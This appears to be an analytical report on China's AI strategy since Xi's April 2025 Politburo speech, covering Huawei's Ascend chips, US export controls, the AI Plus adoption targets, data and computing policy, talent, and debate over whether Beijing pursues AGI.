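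The Chinese developer StepFun designed its Step 3 model to suit Huawei's Ascend 910B, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba had tuned earlier models to Nvidia's H800 and H20. Duchâtel and colleagues note that training a model on domestic chips, unlike running a finished one, means rebuilding the entire chain of tools. Huawei's stated goal is for Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

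Xi's request for chips and software "in coordination" looks most sensible here. A ban on foreign chips creates users for Huawei's CANN software, and those users find its faults. Improving CANN takes many engineers but no machine that only ASML can supply, so state pressure is more likely to succeed in software than in lithography.

### How Huawei makes up for weaker chips

Huawei competes with Nvidia's better chips mainly by connecting more of its own. Its CloudMatrix 384 uses fast optical links to join 384 Ascend 910C processors into one system. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips.

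| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| Computing power per processor (trillion operations a second) | 780 | 2,500 |
| Computing power of the system | about 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Electrical power | about 559 kilowatts | about 145 kilowatts |
| Watts per trillion operations a second | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The Huawei system has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's and uses nearly four times the electricity. To match the Nvidia system's computing power, Huawei would need 231 processors (180,000 divided by 780) and about 335 kilowatts, which is 190 kilowatts more than Nvidia's system uses. Over a year, the difference is about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed seven cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $116,000, which is small compared with the millions of dollars such systems sell for.

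China can supply the power, but it will have more trouble getting over three times as many chips, because production capacity and memory are both scarce. Larger clusters also break down more often and spend more of their time moving data between chips. Huawei is still pursuing them, and in September 2026 it advertised an architecture for making a million processors work as one computer.

Nvidia's chips keep improving too. Bloomberg estimated that Huawei's next chips would deliver only 6% of the performance of Nvidia's best, a figure Duchâtel and colleagues repeat. If that is right, Huawei needs many more chips each year just to keep the gap from widening.

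### The whole-nation system's record in chips

The 2018 list of 35 chokepoint technologies is a useful yardstick because a Chinese state newspaper drew it up. It included lithography machines and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires. Eight years later Zhang still put lithography first and high-end materials close behind. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Engineering compared 26 Chinese manufacturing industries with the world's best. It put chips, chip-making equipment, operating systems and industrial software in the bottom group, where the gap was "huge". In his 2025 speech, Xi called for breakthroughs in much the same areas.

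The state has also wasted a lot of money. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip factory project with a planned cost of 128 billion yuan, had collapsed by early 2021 without making a commercial product. In 2022 investigators detained the head of the state's main chip fund on suspicion of corruption. Local governments built overlapping clusters of factories. Beijing has since reduced their part in the fund and planned to merge some 200 equipment makers into about ten.

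Mathieu Duchâtel replies that foreigners misread the overcapacity. He calls it "intentional inefficiency", in which many companies start, the weak ones fail, and the survivors are strong enough to take world markets. Jeremy Chang, writing in the same publication, says the central government did not necessarily want the overcapacity, which he attributes to the incentives of local officials. Chang's explanation fits the evidence better, because if the government had planned the duplication, it would have less reason to rein it in and Xi would have less reason to scold local officials about it.

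Whether or not it was intended, the method has worked in some parts of the industry. CXMT sold no memory chips before 2019 and is now having a record year. Chinese companies are close to dominating the production of older, simpler chips. In these businesses, companies could buy equipment abroad and improve by producing in volume. Competition among fifty factories helps much less with EUV lithography, because Chinese companies can't buy the machines and a single project has to get everything right.

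Even a sympathetic forecast does not predict full self-reliance in the most advanced chips. Li Xianjun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences expects breakthroughs on 3- to 5-nanometre production lines by 2030, but he predicts a fully domestic supply chain only for chips of the 22-nanometre generation and some way below. He also thinks policy has focused too much on American chokepoints and too little on making Chinese chips competitive.

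### What Chinese AI developers do for computing power

The companies that train China's best models have used foreign chips rather than wait for domestic ones. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is a restricted Blackwell chip. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

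The November rule threatens the legal version of this arrangement. Unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI, another leading developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now delay it until 2027. The chip rule is only part of the reason, because American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* (2026) describes the two measures as jointly squeezing methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

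Developers have a reason to exaggerate, since a gloomy forecast helps excuse a late product and may win them government help. But if Huawei could supply enough suitable chips, losing data centres in Malaysia or Thailand would not delay Moonshot by half a year. For now, the restrictions slow China's leading developers more than domestic production can offset. They also push those developers to buy from Huawei, but the limits on equipment and memory keep Huawei from supplying them all.

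## Wide use or the most advanced AI? Applications, data, computing and talent

How badly the chip shortage hurts China depends on what Xi wants AI for. A factory can check washing-machine panels with a small model on modest hardware, but a developer trying to build the world's best model needs tens of thousands of advanced chips at once.

In DigiChina's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Kristy Loke takes Xi's emphasis on applications as the key to the speech. She thinks Beijing expects to win its competition with the United States through adoption and sees no need to race towards AGI. She connects Xi's emphasis to the "Four Orientations", a formula he introduced in 2020, which she reads as putting economic value first in choosing research priorities. She also notes that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on market reform and access to computing and data rather than putting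 its main resources behind a few chosen AGI developers. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also stresses adoption, but pairs it with self-sufficiency in every layer of the technology.

Matthew Johnson argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) that frontier research and wide use are two parts of one plan, which includes AGI, and that applications do not come first. In his account, wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research brings capabilities that no foreign government can withhold. He cites Xi's call to seize the moment and "win the advantage" (赢得优势), the demand for breakthroughs in basic theory, and the term "new generation AI" (新一代人工智能). The 2017 national AI plan listed general AI models among the research topics under that term, so Johnson reads the speech as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI.

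The label is weak evidence for this, because in 2017 it covered nearly the whole field. The readout of an April 2023 Politburo meeting had called for attention to the development of AGI, so Xi could have named it, but the 2025 readout mentions neither AGI nor language models.

Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, concludes that officials tacitly support AGI if it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. Her argument starts from Xi's request that AI lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research. Foreign AI developers use the same phrase for leaps in what models can do, and she found several senses of it in one *People's Daily* article that March. In the readout, though, the phrase describes how scientists work rather than how capable AI becomes.

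ChinaTalk's contributor calls the text "a continuation of ambiguity". The focus on applications rules out a single technological goal. But one would expect national planning of computing and the sharing of data both from a government preparing for a push for AGI and from one that wants cheaper computing for small manufacturers.

Loke has the better case on priorities. Xi put applications in the headline, and the strengths he listed all help China to use and sell AI. But he also wanted China to get ahead in basic theory, which suggests he was not content for it to follow other countries.

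### AI Plus and what its targets count

The most direct national follow-up came in June 2025, when the industry ministry met to study Xi's latest instructions and ordered the use of large models in key industries, according to Johnson. In August the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the main document of the AI Plus programme for spreading AI through the economy.

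The government launched AI Plus in 2024, the year before Xi's speech, according to Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026) ("AI sweeps through Chinese manufacturing"). The premier's annual report reaffirmed it weeks before the study session, according to China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments*. But the August document follows Xi's wording closely in places. It opens with three of the four strengths he had listed, and its passage on teaching AI at every level of education is nearly identical to his.

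The State Council set a target for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also said China should have become an "intelligent economy" and "smart society" by 2035, but gave no percentage for that goal.

Smart devices here include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. The State Council doesn't say whether the percentages refer to people, companies or products sold, so buying a new phone might count as much as rebuilding a production line. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. She would rather measure output per worker. None of the three targets concerns how capable China's best models are.

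The closest thing to a consistent measure of adoption comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), an official body that surveys internet use. The table combines CNNIC figures reported in Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* and two 2026 Xinhua articles, *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* and *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million*.

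| Date | Users of generative AI | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% |

The number of users rose most, by 266 million, in the half-year when DeepSeek's model became popular. Xi spoke nearly four months into that period, and the government set targets for AI Plus only after it ended, so central government policy can explain little of the rise. Three-quarters of users ask the software questions, which falls short of the industrial transformation Xi wanted.

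Figures for AI use in industry vary widely. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites a figure from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, that puts AI's penetration of "key industries" above 80%. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who said just over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI. The NDRC may be counting any use anywhere in a chosen industry, while the ministry counts companies. The lower figure is more useful because it has a clear denominator, though it leaves out small factories.

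A metal-parts plant in Qingdao makes front panels for washing machines, and a small deviation from the design ruins a panel. According to Xinhua, 80 people spent a year collecting and standardising technical drawings before an AI programming system could learn from them. The system now shortens the development of each new order by about a week and saves over 3 million yuan ($450,000) a year. If each of those 80 people cost the company 100,000 yuan for the year, the preparation cost 8 million yuan, or more than two and a half years of savings.

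Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily (*Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026) that manufacturing faces bigger obstacles than the models. Factories need clean data and very high reliability, every production line is different, and projects cost too much to repeat at scale. If Yang is right, a stronger frontier model would do little for most factories in the near term, and China can pursue much of AI Plus without one. The agents in the 2027 target are harder to deliver without a stronger model, because they have to complete long tasks unsupervised and a weak model makes more mistakes.

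The government has responded by sharing the cost of experiments. It has set up more than 30 "pilot bases" where companies can test AI for a particular industry and turn what works into common standards. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, one of the plans that followed AI Plus, translated by CSET, also provides for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

### Data

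Xi's call to develop and share more data also repeated existing policy. The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023 to manage data as an economic resource, already had a programme called "Data Factor ×" to get industries to use more data. In October 2024 the Party and the government had told local authorities to open more public data.

AI Plus added measures for training models. The State Council wants publicly funded projects to release copyrighted material lawfully, data owners to receive compensation or a share of revenue, and companies to develop data labelling and synthetic data. The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, adds a single national register of data resources and "authorised operation", in which a government licenses an organisation to process public data and supply the results to others.

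The Chinese state holds a vast amount of data that private companies can't easily reach. Trivium China argues in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* that training AI on this data could give domestic developers an edge over foreign competitors. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, asks in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) who will decide which companies get scientific data from state projects, and how much.

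By mid-2026 China had more than 120,000 "high-quality datasets", according to Wang (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* ("China's generative AI users pass 700 million"). Splitting data into more sets raises a count like this, and the count doesn't show how many sets came from public bodies or how many developers use them.

### The national computing network

Xi called for China to plan its computing infrastructure as a whole. The East-West Compute Transfer programme was already placing data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper, to serve the coast. The five-year plan aims for a single national network. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in DigiChina's 2026 forum that the network should pool capacity from many data centres and send work to those with spare machines. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, according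 to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

China's AI computing capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS (quintillion operations a second) at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the figure for the end of June 2026. If officials count at 16-bit precision, 2,185 EFLOPS is equivalent to the capacity of about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Wang gives growth of 177% over the year to June 2026, which implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025. If these figures are comparable, capacity doubled in the second half of 2025 and grew by 37% in the first half of 2026.

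The industry ministry says China uses 71.4% of its computing facilities overall. The figure covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so it doesn't show how busy the AI data centres are. China Electronics News (2026) still called the supply of computing insufficient that August.

China can have idle machines and a shortage of chips at the same time. Schaefer says local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether the local grid could support them or anyone would use them. State companies and government agencies also prefer to run their own servers. China's rate of cloud use is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, so many small installations compete for the same scarce chips. She attributes the drive for efficiency to US export controls. The state can decide who builds data centres and where, though it can do little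 more to speed up chip development.

China has also put into service its first 100,000-chip cluster with all its core hardware and software made domestically. Wang calls the technology "independent and controllable". Inspecting panels in Qingdao does not require a cluster of that size. Its owner could use it to serve millions of ordinary users, but the other obvious use is training very large models, so the cluster is better evidence for Johnson's view than anything in the speech.

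### Research, teaching and talent

The 2017 plan had already called for AI courses in schools, and Beijing's city government announced compulsory AI lessons in March 2025, a month before Xi asked for AI teaching at every level. AI Plus goes beyond courses about AI, with the State Council calling for virtual teachers, "smart learning partners" and schools that focus less on conveying knowledge and more on building abilities. It has since carried these aims into a separate plan for schools and universities, which CSET translated as the *“AI + Education” Action Plan*. The five-year plan adds degree programmes in AI and chips, and more student places for universities that take on major national research tasks.

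China spends 2.8% of its GDP on research, but that figure covers all fields and doesn't show how much goes to AI. Xi had called basic research a weak point, and the government promises in the five-year plan to markedly increase its share of research spending.

Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, has said that pressure to produce results leaves researchers "like ants on a hot wok" (ChinaTalk's translation) and makes them choose less ambitious projects, so money may not be the main difficulty. Xi's request for better ways to evaluate researchers addresses this complaint. The five-year plan calls for judging basic research on originality, with more international peer review, and applied work mainly on what users and the market think of it.

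Evidence on whether researchers stay in China or return from abroad is poor. ETO's *Xi speaks on AI* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, advertised an item on "Beijing's flood of returnees" a week after the speech, but the headline gives no numbers. Some prominent researchers have returned, such as Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, to found a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing in 2020. But ChinaTalk reports that foreign experience now hurts some careers more than it helps them, above all in government. The five-year plan includes a new immigration system for high-technology talent, which suggests that officials don't expect returnees and domestic graduates to be enough.

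### Local governments and weak projects

Three days after the speech, Trivium China warned that local officials would "blindly back local champions" and waste money, at least in the short term. Anhui province was already offering subsidies worth millions of dollars to winners of a "general AI" competition in 2023, according to Johnson.

Much of what has happened since fits the warning. Arcesati describes local governments short of cash "jumping on the AI Plus bandwagon" while many AI companies struggle to make a profit. In its AI development plan for 2026–2030, issued in July 2026, Chongqing cites Xi's remarks on AI, copies the national 90% target for 2030 and promises core "intelligent economy" industries worth more than 250 billion yuan. China's core AI industry is now worth about 1.2 trillion yuan, so Chongqing's target equals about a fifth of the current national total if the categories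 match.

At a national conference on cities in July 2025, Xi asked whether every province needed to rush into AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. The five-year plan calls for "orderly" building of data centres. In December Xinhua was still relaying advice against adopting AI just because others were, in education, healthcare and public administration. Nobody has published a tally of failed AI projects, so the scale of the waste is unknown.

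### Has the balance moved?

At the January 2026 study session on future industries, Xi put more stress on the frontier, though the readout doesn't mention AI by name. He said how fast such industries grow depends largely on the extent of scientific breakthroughs, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). But he also wanted scientists to work on questions posed by industry, with companies in the lead and each region developing what suits it.

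Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, counts 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan, compared with six in the previous one. Most are about putting AI to use. The planners also call for research on new model designs, feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters, and a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". They say China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

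Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The claim depends on how one reads the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, which Johnson also quotes from the 2017 plan. Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI", because the Chinese words describe the range of uses rather than likeness to a human mind. Xinhua's English wording somewhat weakens her point. Trivium and Costigan agree that "explore" is a cautious verb, and Trivium suggests that Beijing isn't convinced that today's method of building ever larger models is the only route.

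Johnson had also seen AGI in AI Plus, but he reads too much into the document. He describes the "AI-native enterprises" it promotes as having operations rooted in general intelligence, whereas the State Council wrote only that they should be based on AI. A more accurate commentary in the *South China Morning Post* finds that the document stops short of pursuing AGI, but that its attention to basic capabilities points to ambitions beyond immediate applications.

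Frontier research has therefore gained a clearer place in Chinese policy since April 2025, but adoption remains the priority. Chorzempa warns against overstating the contrast with the United States, whose AI action plan also promotes both development and wide use. Still, Chinese officials have percentage targets for the use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030, and none for model capability. The tasks for the year in the 2026 Government Work Report include expanding AI Plus and supporting open-source models, but Costigan points out that the report doesn't mention AGI.
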